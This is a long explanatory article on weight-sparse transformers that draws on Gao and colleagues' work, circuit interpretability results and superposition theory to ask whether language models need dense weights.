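# What the cost of training weight-sparse transformers shows about whether neural networks need dense weights

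## Dense weights, sparse weights and three meanings of "necessary"

A weight-sparse transformer is a language model in which most of the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each internal connection, are exactly zero. In ordinary, dense language models, nearly every weight is nonzero. Researchers build weight-sparse models because networks with few connections are easier for a person to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. At the same total size, these models predict text less well than dense ones, and matching a dense model takes far more computation. This might mean that neural networks need dense weights, or only that the usual way of training produces them, and the answer depends largely on what "need" means.

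### Weights, neurons and the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. At each position in the text it holds a list of d numbers, where d is a fixed width such as 768 or 2,048. Researchers call this list the residual stream and each of its d slots a channel. Every layer computes an update and adds it to the list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the two additions in layer ℓ as

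h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attn stands for attention, which moves information between positions in the text. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately and contains the neurons:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂.

W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, which are tables of numbers. With 2,048 channels and 8,192 neurons, W₁ has 8,192 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. The entry in row i and column j sets how strongly channel j pushes neuron i up or down. Each neuron multiplies each channel's value by the matching weight, adds the results and a constant from b₁, and applies σ, a function that roughly keeps positive sums and brings negative ones close to zero. W₂ then sets how much each neuron adds to each channel. Attention has its own weight matrices.

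A zero in row i and column j means that channel j has no direct effect on neuron i, whatever the text. The density of a model is the fraction of its weights that are nonzero, and its sparsity is one minus the density. L0 is the number of nonzero weights, while the total parameter count also includes the zeros. If one in a thousand entries of W₁ were nonzero, the average neuron would keep about two of its 2,048 inputs.

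That is why sparse weights make a network easier for people to understand. Researchers explain a network's behaviour by looking for a circuit, a subset of units and connections that carries it out. In the circuits of Gao and colleagues, each connection is a single nonzero weight, so the simplest MLP circuit, one neuron with one input channel and one output channel, has two connections. In a dense model of the same width, that neuron would have 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, and a researcher would have to show that almost all of them make no difference to the behaviour.

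Dense weights may also serve a purpose, by letting a small network do the work of a much larger one. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network represents more features (recognisable concepts or properties of the text) than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions instead of one channel or neuron each. Gao and colleagues describe the same idea in terms of weights, with a dense model approximating the computations of a much larger, untangled sparse network. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as the hypothesis predicts, but this can happen even in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

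Researchers usually use pretraining loss to measure how much sparsity harms a model. This loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. Lower is better, and a loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5 per cent for the right token. The capability penalty of sparse weights is the rise in this loss, or the extra size or computation needed to avoid it.

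### Two kinds of sparsity that leave the weights dense

Weights stay the same from one input to the next. Activations, the numbers that neurons put out, change with every token. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, define activation sparsity as the tendency of many activations to be zero or close to zero, in a pattern that depends on the input. Recent language models produce few exact zeros, because their version of σ is a smooth curve, so the researchers set the smallest activations to zero themselves and recorded how far they could go before a model lost more than 1 per cent of its accuracy. Larger models generally tolerated more. This is evidence that few neurons matter for any one token. It does not show that the network could do without the weights of the others, since a neuron that is idle on one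 sentence may be essential to the next. (The models of Gao and colleagues have some activation sparsity too, with about one activation in four nonzero.)

Mixture-of-experts models are also called "sparse" because they use only some of their weights on each token. They split the MLP in a layer into many smaller networks, called experts. A small learned router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones run. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* report (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, about 3 per cent, are active on a given token. The other 97 per cent are ordinary nonzero weights that stay in memory for use on other tokens, so Gao and colleagues class mixture-of-experts models as weight-dense. The commercial success of these models is therefore not evidence that networks work well with most of their weights at zero.

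### Necessary for what?

Dense weights might be necessary to represent a computation with a given number of neurons, to find that computation by training, or to run it efficiently on existing chips. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

The question of representation is whether any setting of the weights, with most of them zero, computes the function. A dense network of the same shape can also use every sparse setting, so the best sparse network can at most match the best dense one. The more important question is how much bigger the sparse network has to be. Gao and colleagues point out that widening a network while holding the number of nonzero weights (L0) fixed makes it strictly more expressive, because the choice of which weights are nonzero also carries information, roughly L0 × log N bits for a network with N weight positions.

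However, extra neurons cannot always make up for missing connections. *On the expressivity of sparse maxout networks* (Grillo and Hofmann, 2025) studies networks whose neurons output the largest of several weighted sums, and in which each neuron outside the first and last layers can use only a fixed number of outputs from the layer before. If that number is two and the task is to find the largest of many values, the network has to compare them in pairs, so ℓ layers can handle 2^ℓ values. With enough layers, such networks can represent any function in the broad class the paper considers. But Grillo and Hofmann proved that, for any fixed number of layers, a fully connected network with two hidden layers can compute some functions that no sparse network can, however wide it is, so dense connections can substitute for depth. The theorem covers only exact representation of functions chosen to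 be hard, and it leaves open whether predicting text involves any of them.

A good sparse network may exist and still be hard to find. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one in the direction that lowers the loss, and weights that the finished network does not need may help along the way. Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*, saw signs of this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They trained a dense network while gradually removing its smallest weights, then trained a new network from scratch with only the surviving connections, called the mask. The new network ended up worse than the pruned one, even though the loss fell all the way along a straight line from its starting weights to the pruned network's weights. Once training had settled in the worse solution, the researchers found no downhill route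 to the better one within the mask, but they consistently found a nearly downhill route through dense networks.

The distinction between whether a sparse network exists and whether anyone can find it also applies to work on "lottery tickets". Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) proposed that a dense, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that could be trained alone to comparable accuracy. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), later experiments and theory strongly support the existence of such subnetworks, but nobody has a practical way to identify them in advance. The original method required training the whole dense network first.

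The fact that trained networks are dense is only weak evidence that they need to be. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) notes that gradient-based training typically does not produce sparse weights unless researchers add a penalty or constraint that favours them. Without one, the optimiser will leave a useless weight at some small value instead of setting it to exactly zero.

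Hardware also favors dense weights. Graphics processors multiply matrices in large contiguous blocks, using special circuits called Tensor Cores. Gao and colleagues put the half-precision throughput of these circuits on Nvidia's H100 chip at about 989 trillion operations per second, against about 60 trillion for everything else on the chip. Zeros scattered through a matrix break up the blocks, so the chip either uses Tensor Cores to multiply by zero or falls back on its slower circuits. A model with a thousandth of the nonzero weights therefore needs far more than a thousandth of the computing time. Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips could not fully remove this disadvantage, because delivering each weight individually takes wiring that block-by-block designs avoid. This gives companies a strong reason to prefer dense models, but it has no bearing on whether a sparse network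 could compute the same function.

### Why a success shows more than a failure

If a sparse model matches a dense one, dense weights are not needed to represent whatever that performance requires. A single clear case is enough to show this, but only for the task and measure on which the two models matched. It does not rule out that density helped during training.

A sparse model that performs worse than a dense one is much weaker evidence than a sparse model that matches it. The sparse model may lack the expressive power, its training may have gone badly, or the comparison may have been unfair to it. The size of the shortfall alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

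An experiment in *Sign-In to the Lottery* (Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily bad training can be mistaken for a lack of expressive power. It again used ResNet-50, with 90 per cent of the weights at zero. A method that alternates dense and sparse phases of training reached 74.7 per cent accuracy. Restarting from random weights with the same final mask gave 70.6 per cent, a drop that could be mistaken for a limit of sparse networks. But restarting with that mask, random magnitudes and the signs of the trained weights (whether each was positive or negative) gave 74.9 per cent. Both restarts used the same connections, so the drop was a failure of training. The signs came from a run with dense phases, however, so density still mattered for the search in this experiment.

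Unfair comparison is a subtler problem, because "the same size" has no neutral definition. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared a dense model with a standard mixture-of-experts model that performs nearly the same number of operations per token. The mixture-of-experts model reached a much lower loss, 2.22 against 2.452, but it also needed more memory because it stored about three and a half times as many parameters (363.7 million against 103.5 million). Weight-sparse models can be matched to a dense model in even more ways: by all weight positions, by nonzero weights only, or by time on the chip. Each measure gives a different dense model to compare against.

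A shortfall is evidence of a real limit if it persists as training methods improve and under each reasonable way of matching the models. One poor result from one training recipe is far from enough to show this.

### Sparse in which coordinates?

Even the number of zeros depends on the coordinates in which one writes the weights. The d channels of the residual stream are axes of a d-dimensional space, and one can rotate them. Suppose Q is a rotation, so that QᵀQ is the identity matrix. If we replace the stream h by Qh and W₁ by W₁Qᵀ, the neurons receive (W₁Qᵀ)(Qh) = W₁h, exactly as before. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) identifies the normalisation step, which rescales the stream before each layer uses it, as the only obstacle to such a rotation. *ARO* (2026) shows that the common form called RMSNorm is not an obstacle. If every matrix that touches the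 stream is rotated to match, the transformer computes exactly the same function.

Consider a neuron with weights 1 and 0 on two channels. Turn the axes by 45 degrees and its weights become 0.71 and 0.71. In the same way a rotation can turn a mostly-zero transformer into one with hardly any zeros and identical predictions. (In the models of Gao and colleagues this would not quite work, since they also zero the smaller activations along the existing axes.)

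Rotating a dense network into a sparse one is harder. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 adjustable angles and can generally set roughly that many weights to zero. A standard eight-layer transformer has around 96d² weights in its layers, so rotation alone would zero about 0.5% of them, unless a sparse structure was already hidden in the network. The neurons cannot be rotated, because σ acts on each one separately and so fixes their axes.

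Ordinary training does little to determine which axes the stream uses. Some axes do become special in practice, as *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports, and earlier work traces this effect to Adam, a common optimiser. But *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared independently trained copies of the same transformer, including nine of a 70-million-parameter language model, and found that their coordinates differ approximately by random rotations. Some of the density in an ordinary weight matrix may therefore be an accident of the axes that training produced.

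The capability penalty can be explained in two ways. Dense networks may fit more computation into their neurons than sparse networks of any comparable size could, in which case sparse networks perform worse because they lack that extra computation. Alternatively, equally capable sparse networks of comparable size may exist, and the penalty may reflect training methods, chips and comparisons that all favour dense networks.

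## How the weight-sparse transformers were trained and what they lost

The main evidence for a capability penalty in language models comes from one set of experiments by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. They released the work in November 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They trained transformers that differed in width and number of nonzero weights. For each one, they measured how well it predicted text and how large a circuit was left when they cut the model down to the parts a simple task required.

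### The training procedure

The models closely follow GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Most have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, and they process at most 256 tokens at a time. The training data is about 35 billion tokens of Python code generated by two other OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. About 10 billion of these tokens are deliberately simple and repetitive code, while the other 25 billion are closer to the full variety of Python. Some of the smaller experiments use only the simple part.

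Nobody decides in advance which weights will be zero. At each training step the AdamW optimiser, a standard form of gradient descent, updates every weight, including those that are currently zero. The training program then keeps the k entries of each matrix with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero:

W ← top_k(W + ΔW)

Here ΔW is the optimiser's update, and k is the same fraction of the entries in every matrix. A weight at zero comes back only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest weight that would otherwise survive. Otherwise, it returns to zero and starts again at the next step. Because the optimiser works on every position in the matrix, a training step takes at least as much computation as one for a dense model of the same total size.

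The zeros come in gradually. Every model starts out dense, and the number of weights allowed to be nonzero falls in a straight line over the first half of training. For a model with N weight positions and a final target of L0, the number allowed after a fraction p of training is

N − 2p(N − L0), for p up to 0.5.

The sparsest models end up with about one weight in 1,000. On this schedule, such a model still has half its weights a quarter of the way through training and a tenth of them after 45 per cent. It falls to one in 1,000 over about the next 5 per cent, then stays at that density for the second half of training. For the largest and sparsest models, Gao and colleagues stretched the decline over the first 80 per cent of training, so the drop from one weight in ten to one in 1,000 took about 8 per cent. They also multiplied the learning rate (the size of each update) by 1/√L0, because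 sparser models worked better with larger updates. A thousandfold fall in L0 multiplies the learning rate by about 32.

The researchers made two further changes to the standard design. At many points inside each layer, the model keeps only the quarter of its activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. They also added a bigram table, which holds one number for every ordered pair of tokens and adjusts the prediction using only the most recent token. The table records which tokens commonly follow which, so the sparse weights don't need to store this information.

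The bigram table is fully dense and large for models of this kind, with about 4.2 million entries for a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. The smallest L0 in the experiments is 0.9 million, so that count cannot include the table. The figure of one weight in 1,000 therefore describes only the transformer itself, and the dense table helps lower the reported losses somewhat, though its job is very simple.

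### Scoring how readable a model is

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which a model has to choose between two possible next tokens in Python code. In one, it must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. In another, it must follow a variable name with `.add` if the variable is a set and with `+=` if it is a string, and only an earlier line shows which type it is. In others, it must choose whether the program should open a file for reading or writing, given the file's name, or which word fits a certain kind of loop.

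For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest set of nodes in the model that could still do it. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point at which a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight joining two nodes.

Deleting a node means freezing its activation at its average value over the training text, so that it carries no information about the current input. The search gives every node an adjustable number and keeps the node if that number is positive. It trains these numbers to reduce the model's loss on the task plus a penalty for each node that remains. The step from "deleted" to "kept" has no useful slope for gradient descent, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. Finally, the program adjusts the number of nodes until the task loss is exactly 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of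 about 86 per cent for the right answer.

For each of the 20 tasks, the researchers counted the edges among the surviving nodes. The score is the geometric mean of these counts (the 20th root of their product), which limits the influence of a few very large circuits. The researchers repeated the search with 256 different settings for each combination of model and task, because early attempts tended to give poor results. Even so, the search often left in nodes that they could remove by hand. The reported sizes are therefore upper limits on the size of the smallest circuit that would pass the test.

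Removing everything outside a circuit shows that the circuit is enough for the task. To check that the model also relies on the circuit, the researchers deleted only the circuit's nodes from the full model, and performance on the task fell sharply.

### The circuit that closes strings

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The clearest circuit the team found determines which mark to use. It relies on attention, which works through queries, keys and values.

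An attention layer contains many heads that run side by side. In each head, every position in the text produces a key and a value, and the current position also produces a query. The head multiplies the query by each key and turns the results into proportions that add up to one. These determine how much information the head takes from each position. Its output is the average of the values, weighted by those proportions.

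OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, divides the circuit into four steps:

1. The opening quotation mark sets one residual channel if it is single and a different channel if it is double.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels and write to two new ones. The first new channel is positive for any opening quotation mark. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
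3. At the end of the string, one head in a later attention layer uses the first new channel as its key and the second as its value. Its query is a positive constant, so nearly all of its attention goes to the opening mark, and its output is that mark's type.
4. The head writes the type to a fifth residual channel, and the model predicts the matching closing mark.

The full circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. Its two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the model, so the task uses about a fifth of those edges. In a dense model with 2,048 residual channels, the same four components would have 16,384 such connections.

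This example is much simpler than most. In the main comparison across models, the average circuit has between about 500 and 4,000 edges. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to interpret by hand because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the notes that accompany the released models, the string-closing circuit comes from an older model with 118 million total parameters, trained by a slightly different method.

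The circuit for closing nested lists illustrates the difficulty better. One channel is active at every open bracket. An attention head averages this channel over the text so far, and the average is higher inside a nested list. A second head uses the average to determine whether the model outputs one closing bracket or two.

The researchers tested two predictions of this explanation. Each bracket contributes only 1/n to the average in a text of n tokens, so the model should fail on very long lists. A stray open bracket in an earlier comment should also raise the average and make the model close a simple list with two brackets. Both predictions held for the full model, which is good evidence that the explanation is at least partly right. But the six channels it covers have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and it leaves out another 59 attention channels and neurons with 1,217 more connections.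 The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing what task to look for.

### Smaller circuits at equal loss

To test whether sparse weights make circuits smaller, Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense model that had about the same pretraining loss. In each model, they searched for circuits that reached a target task loss, which they varied from about 0.5 nats down to a few thousandths of a nat. At every target, the sparse model's circuits had roughly 16 times fewer edges, averaged over the tasks.

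A weak model may have small circuits simply because it does less, but comparing models at equal loss largely rules out this explanation. The matched pair also shows that, on this text and at this level of loss, a network does not need dense weights if it can be much larger. The researchers estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar capability.

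The factor of 16 comes partly from how the researchers count edges. They count each nonzero weight between the remaining nodes as an edge, and in a dense model almost every possible connection has a nonzero weight. A dense circuit would therefore have many more edges than a sparse one with the same number of nodes. Counting edges is a reasonable way to measure how much a person has to read, but it does not show that the dense model uses 16 times as many meaningful steps.

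An independent replication suggests that this explains only part of the result. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories and counted nodes instead of edges. On two of the three tasks, both of which involved matching pronouns to names, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. Drori also found that circuits from this kind of search can misrepresent how the full model works.

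Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They set individual weights to zero and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed. They then had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "the current word is `import` or `from`". To test a rule on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. For a rule to count as good, this had to recover at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 25 per cent.

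About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights the researchers sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models passed consistently. In Drori's sparse and dense models, which share an architecture and training text, the rates were 9.6 per cent and 1.5 per cent respectively. These rates depend heavily on which language model writes the rules, but the sparse models did better with all four that the researchers tried. This comparison is weaker than the matched pair in one respect, because the models did not have equal loss. The results still show that the difference in readability doesn't depend on one method of finding circuits, and that most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no simple explanation of this kind.

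### What counts as capability

Gao and colleagues use "capability" to mean pretraining loss on their Python data. They did not test whether the models could write a working program, fix a bug or follow an instruction. They used the 20 tasks to measure circuit size, and the tasks are easy enough that a good circuit can get almost every answer right.

The losses are low, mainly because this text is easy to predict. In the main comparison, they range from roughly 0.9 nats, a typical probability of about 41 per cent for the right token, to 1.3 nats, or about 27 per cent. Guessing at random among 2,048 tokens would give a loss of 7.6 nats.

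The loss is very different on other text. OpenAI has not released the original training data, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ran their chosen model on a public collection of Python code. Its loss was 2.34 nats, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 10 per cent. The loss rose to 3.70 on simple English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia. The models are specialised for a narrow kind of code, and sparsity may reduce performance by a different amount on broader text.

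If dense weights are useful because they let a network hold many more concepts than it has neurons, they should help most on text that involves many concepts. The models were trained on repetitive Python with a context of 256 tokens, which involves relatively few. The experiments could therefore understate how much sparse weights would harm a general-purpose model, but they do not test this directly because all of the models learned from the same kind of data.

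### How the loss changed with sparsity and size

Gao and colleagues trained models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights and about 7 million to 1.9 billion total parameters. They plotted each model's loss against its average circuit size. The best combinations form a frontier along which reducing the loss requires larger circuits.

When the researchers kept the total size fixed and allowed fewer nonzero weights, the models became less capable (their loss rose) and their circuits became smaller. Loss varies by about 0.4 nats across the whole plot, which reflects changes in both the number of nonzero weights and total size. An increase of 0.4 nats means that the typical probability the model assigns to the right token falls by about a third.

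Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights (L0) fixed lowered the loss and made the circuits smaller. Doubling the width doubles the number of neurons and channels but roughly quadruples the number of positions where a weight could go. With the same number of nonzero weights, each neuron has half as many connections on average, which makes it easier to understand, and there are far more ways to place those connections.

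This second result suggests that low density is not harmful in itself in these experiments. A network with 7.4 million nonzero weights has a density of 25 per cent if it has 29.7 million weight positions, and 1.6 per cent if it has 475 million. The trend that Gao and colleagues report implies that the larger network predicts better, although it is about 16 times sparser. Loss rises when a network of a given size has fewer nonzero weights, but extra width can offset some of that rise.

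Activation sparsity has a less consistent effect. Keeping fewer activations improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size at first, but beyond a certain point it produced models with higher loss and larger circuits than others. The researchers kept a quarter of the activations in most of their models.

More training data did not improve the trade-off either. Training on more tokens lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so a sparse model can become less readable as it improves, even if its density stays the same. The researchers do not explain why. Perhaps a model with a fixed number of connections can keep improving only by using the same units for several purposes, which would make each task harder to separate from the rest.

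The directions of the main effects are more reliable than any single figure for the size of the penalty. Gao and colleagues ran many of their experiments at different times with slightly different settings, and they warn that numbers from different plots are hard to compare. Training details also have a large effect on the loss. In tests on smaller models with altered recipes and learning rates, the losses ranged from about 1.15 to 1.9 nats, a wider spread than in the main comparison.

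### The limit on scale

Gao and colleagues report that building larger sparse models reduces the penalty, but they found it difficult to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026, a year after the original work.

Part of the difficulty is how fast the network would have to grow. Suppose a model stays readable only if the average neuron keeps the same number of connections. The number of nonzero weights can then grow only in proportion to the width, while the number of weight positions grows with the square of the width. Ten times as many nonzero weights would therefore require about 100 times as many positions. A network with 14.8 million nonzero weights in 1.9 billion positions would grow to one with 148 million in 190 billion. With the current method, the optimiser would have to update all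 190 billion at every training step.

Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020. But they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable dense ones, mainly because hardware handles scattered zeros inefficiently.

In the circuits for more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes, and those nodes also did other work, though much less than in dense models. This overlap bears on whether the computation itself needs dense weights. The researchers suggest that much wider networks, with millions of units per layer instead of thousands, might separate these concepts completely. They also suggest that a little of this overlap, called superposition, might be fundamentally useful to a network, in which case some would remain at any width.

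## The case that density does necessary work

The overlap that Gao and colleagues found in their sparse models may be a remnant of something that ordinary networks depend on. According to the superposition hypothesis, a dense network packs the computations of a much larger sparse network into a limited number of neurons. If so, setting most of its weights to zero without adding neurons removes capacity, and the loss has to rise however good the training is. Estimates from the theory behind this argument suggest that dense weights can save a great many neurons, but it is much less clear that they save nonzero weights.

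### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to squeeze a list of feature values x into fewer numbers and then recover it:

h = Wx, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Wᵢ, column i of W, is the direction that represents feature i. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error of the recovered values, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ.

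If the ReLU is left out, the loss behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference, which grows when directions overlap and one feature affects the value read for another. In this linear case, storing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total loss. The ReLU changes this when features are rare. If only one feature is active, the ReLU removes negative interference, and a slightly negative b removes small positive interference as well.

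Elhage and colleagues gave one such network five features and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always active, it kept only the two most important. When each was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon overlap by about 0.31, which a bias can cancel, and non-neighbouring directions overlap by about −0.81, which the ReLU cancels.

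The example also shows how dense weights help at a fixed width. A feature with only one nonzero weight has to lie along an axis, and two axes give only four directions. The fifth feature fits only if some features have nonzero weights on both dimensions. The gain is far larger with more dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with dimension.

Language may suit this scheme well. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people with a modest public profile, including some of the researchers, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. A network without room for such features would lose a little on each, and there may be an enormous number of them. But the researchers gave their toy networks ready-made features that were rare by design, and they say it is very unclear how much carries over to real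 models.

### Computing with shared neurons

Storing features is only useful if the network can also compute with them. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons would serve only 20 features. When the features were rare enough, every neuron in the trained network handled several. In one arrangement the researchers traced, one feature strongly disturbed the output for another, and a second neuron pushed that output below zero, so the final ReLU removed the error.

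Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, worked out how far such sharing can go for logical ANDs. The AND of two features is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute it as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but covering every pair of m features this way takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons. Their alternative connects each neuron, with weights of 1, to a random group of features and gives it a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its group are active. To read the AND of a particular pair, they average the neurons whose groups contain both features.

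A small version with hand-picked groups shows how this works. Eight features, A to H, form 28 pairs. One can choose 14 groups of four so that any three features appear together in exactly one group, which means that any two features share exactly three groups. For A and B, these could be ABCD, ABEF and ABGH. The reading for "A and B" is then the average of three neurons:

| Active features | ABCD | ABEF | ABGH | Reading for "A and B" |
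|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| C, D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| C, E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, D, E | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When at most two features are active, counting any reading above one half as "yes" gives the right answer for all 28 pairs. With four active features, the method fails because the reading in the last row is as high as the reading for a true pair, so sharing neurons works only when features are rarely active.

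The 14 shared neurons replace 28 separate ones but have the same number of nonzero input weights. Fourteen neurons with four inputs each have 56, and so do 28 neurons with two inputs each. The shared version fits these weights into a matrix half the size, so the matrix is twice as dense. It also needs three weights to read each answer, while the separate version needs one.

Hänni and colleagues proved that, for large m, the number of neurons can be far smaller than the number of pairs. When at most a fixed number of features are active at once and each reading may be off by at most ε, a width proportional to log⁸ m/ε² is enough if each feature has its own input. If the input features share dimensions, as in a transformer's residual stream, the width is about √m/ε², ignoring powers of log m. For a deep circuit with m features per layer and at most s active, they alternate layers that compute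 with layers that correct errors, which raises the width to about m^(2/3)s².

These results apply as m grows without limit, and may guarantee little at realistic sizes. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that log⁸ m is about 25 billion for a million features. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so the saving could disappear once ε and the unknown constants are included.

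The two single-layer constructions also differ in density. When each feature has its own input, the probability that a neuron connects to a given feature shrinks as the network widens, so the input weights are sparse even though features share neurons. When features share input dimensions, each neuron must first separate its features from the mixture, which generally takes nonzero weights on nearly every dimension. The need for dense weights therefore comes mainly from packing the inputs into a narrow stream, and a wider stream would reduce that need.

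### Neurons, parameters or both

If dense weights save neurons, a sparse model should do worse than a dense one of the same width. If dense weights also save parameters, the sparse model should do worse even with the same number of nonzero weights. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives bounds on both the neurons and the parameters a network needs.

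In their main problem, a network has a fixed architecture, and its weights determine which list of m′ ANDs it computes, each on two of m input features. The order of the list matters, and at most two inputs are active at once. They proved that:

- Specifying the weights takes at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits. This holds for any architecture, and even if the network makes mistakes on a fixed fraction of the relevant inputs, as long as the fraction is below one half.
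- If the network consists of a fixed number of square n × n layers with a fixed number of bits per weight, n must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′).
- An explicit network with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons and m′ log² m′ parameters computes any such list without error. It has a fixed number of layers, and copies can run one after another without errors building up.

A layer of n neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n such features. That is far more than the n it could compute if each feature had its own neuron, but far fewer than the exponential number it could store.

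The lower bound follows from counting. A network that can perform any of K different tasks, depending on its weights, needs at least log₂ K bits of weights to distinguish them. With 1,000 input features there are 499,500 possible pairs, so specifying an ordered list of 10,000 pairs takes about 189,000 bits. The table compares three networks for this task. The lower bound assumes 16 bits per weight, and the unknown constants in the construction are set to one. The figures are for a single weight matrix, although the construction uses several.

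| Network | Neurons | Nonzero weights | Weight positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per AND | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10 million |
| Adler and Shavit's construction | about 1,300 | up to 1.8 million | 1.8 million |
| Smallest the lower bound allows | about 110 | about 12,000 | about 12,000 |

The dense construction has about an eighth of the sparse network's neurons and a sixth of its weight positions, but may have nearly 90 times as many nonzero weights. Even a perfect dense network, which nobody has shown to exist, would need more than half as many nonzero weights as the sparse one. The sparse network needs so few because its information is in the positions of its connections. Every input weight is 1, and naming each neuron's pair of inputs takes about 19 bits, so the list takes almost exactly the minimum of 189,000 bits.

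The same counting shows when to expect a penalty from sparsity. At a density of one in 1,000, each nonzero weight carries 16 bits for its value and about 11 for its position. A dense network with the same number of positions can hold nearly 600 times as much information, so the sparse network will do worse on a task that needs more information than it can hold, however well it is trained. But if the two networks have the same number of nonzero weights, the sparse one can hold about 1.7 times as much as the dense one, and this argument gives no reason to expect a penalty. These figures are upper limits, and training may leave either network far below them.

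The bounds also depend on the task. Adler and Shavit consider a network that must be able to compute any list in a large family, and a single fixed function may need far less. The networks of Hänni and colleagues compute every pair, so there is no list to choose, and they can be narrower than Adler and Shavit's lower bound would suggest. Language probably involves both kinds of task, since grammar is fairly regular, while facts such as people's birthplaces are closer to an arbitrary list.

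The resources their construction needs also grow quickly with the number of features active together, by a factor on the order of v2ᵛ log m for v active features. With ten active features, v2ᵛ is already 10,240. If real networks have dozens of features active on each token, this method would save nothing. Hänni and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a significant share of the features in real networks are sparse.

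### Whether training finds these solutions

Even if a proof shows that some dense network can share its neurons efficiently, gradient descent may not find that network. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports a toy network trained to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, with few neurons but ample parameters. It learned dense circuits even though it was far from the theoretical limits.

Another experiment shows that whether networks share neurons between features can depend on the loss. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes networks with 50 neurons that had to apply ReLU separately to 100 rare features. Networks trained on the squared error handled half the features and dropped the rest, as if neurons could not be shared. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, learned all 100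 about equally well. Language models train on neither loss, so the experiment leaves open which behaviour they would show.

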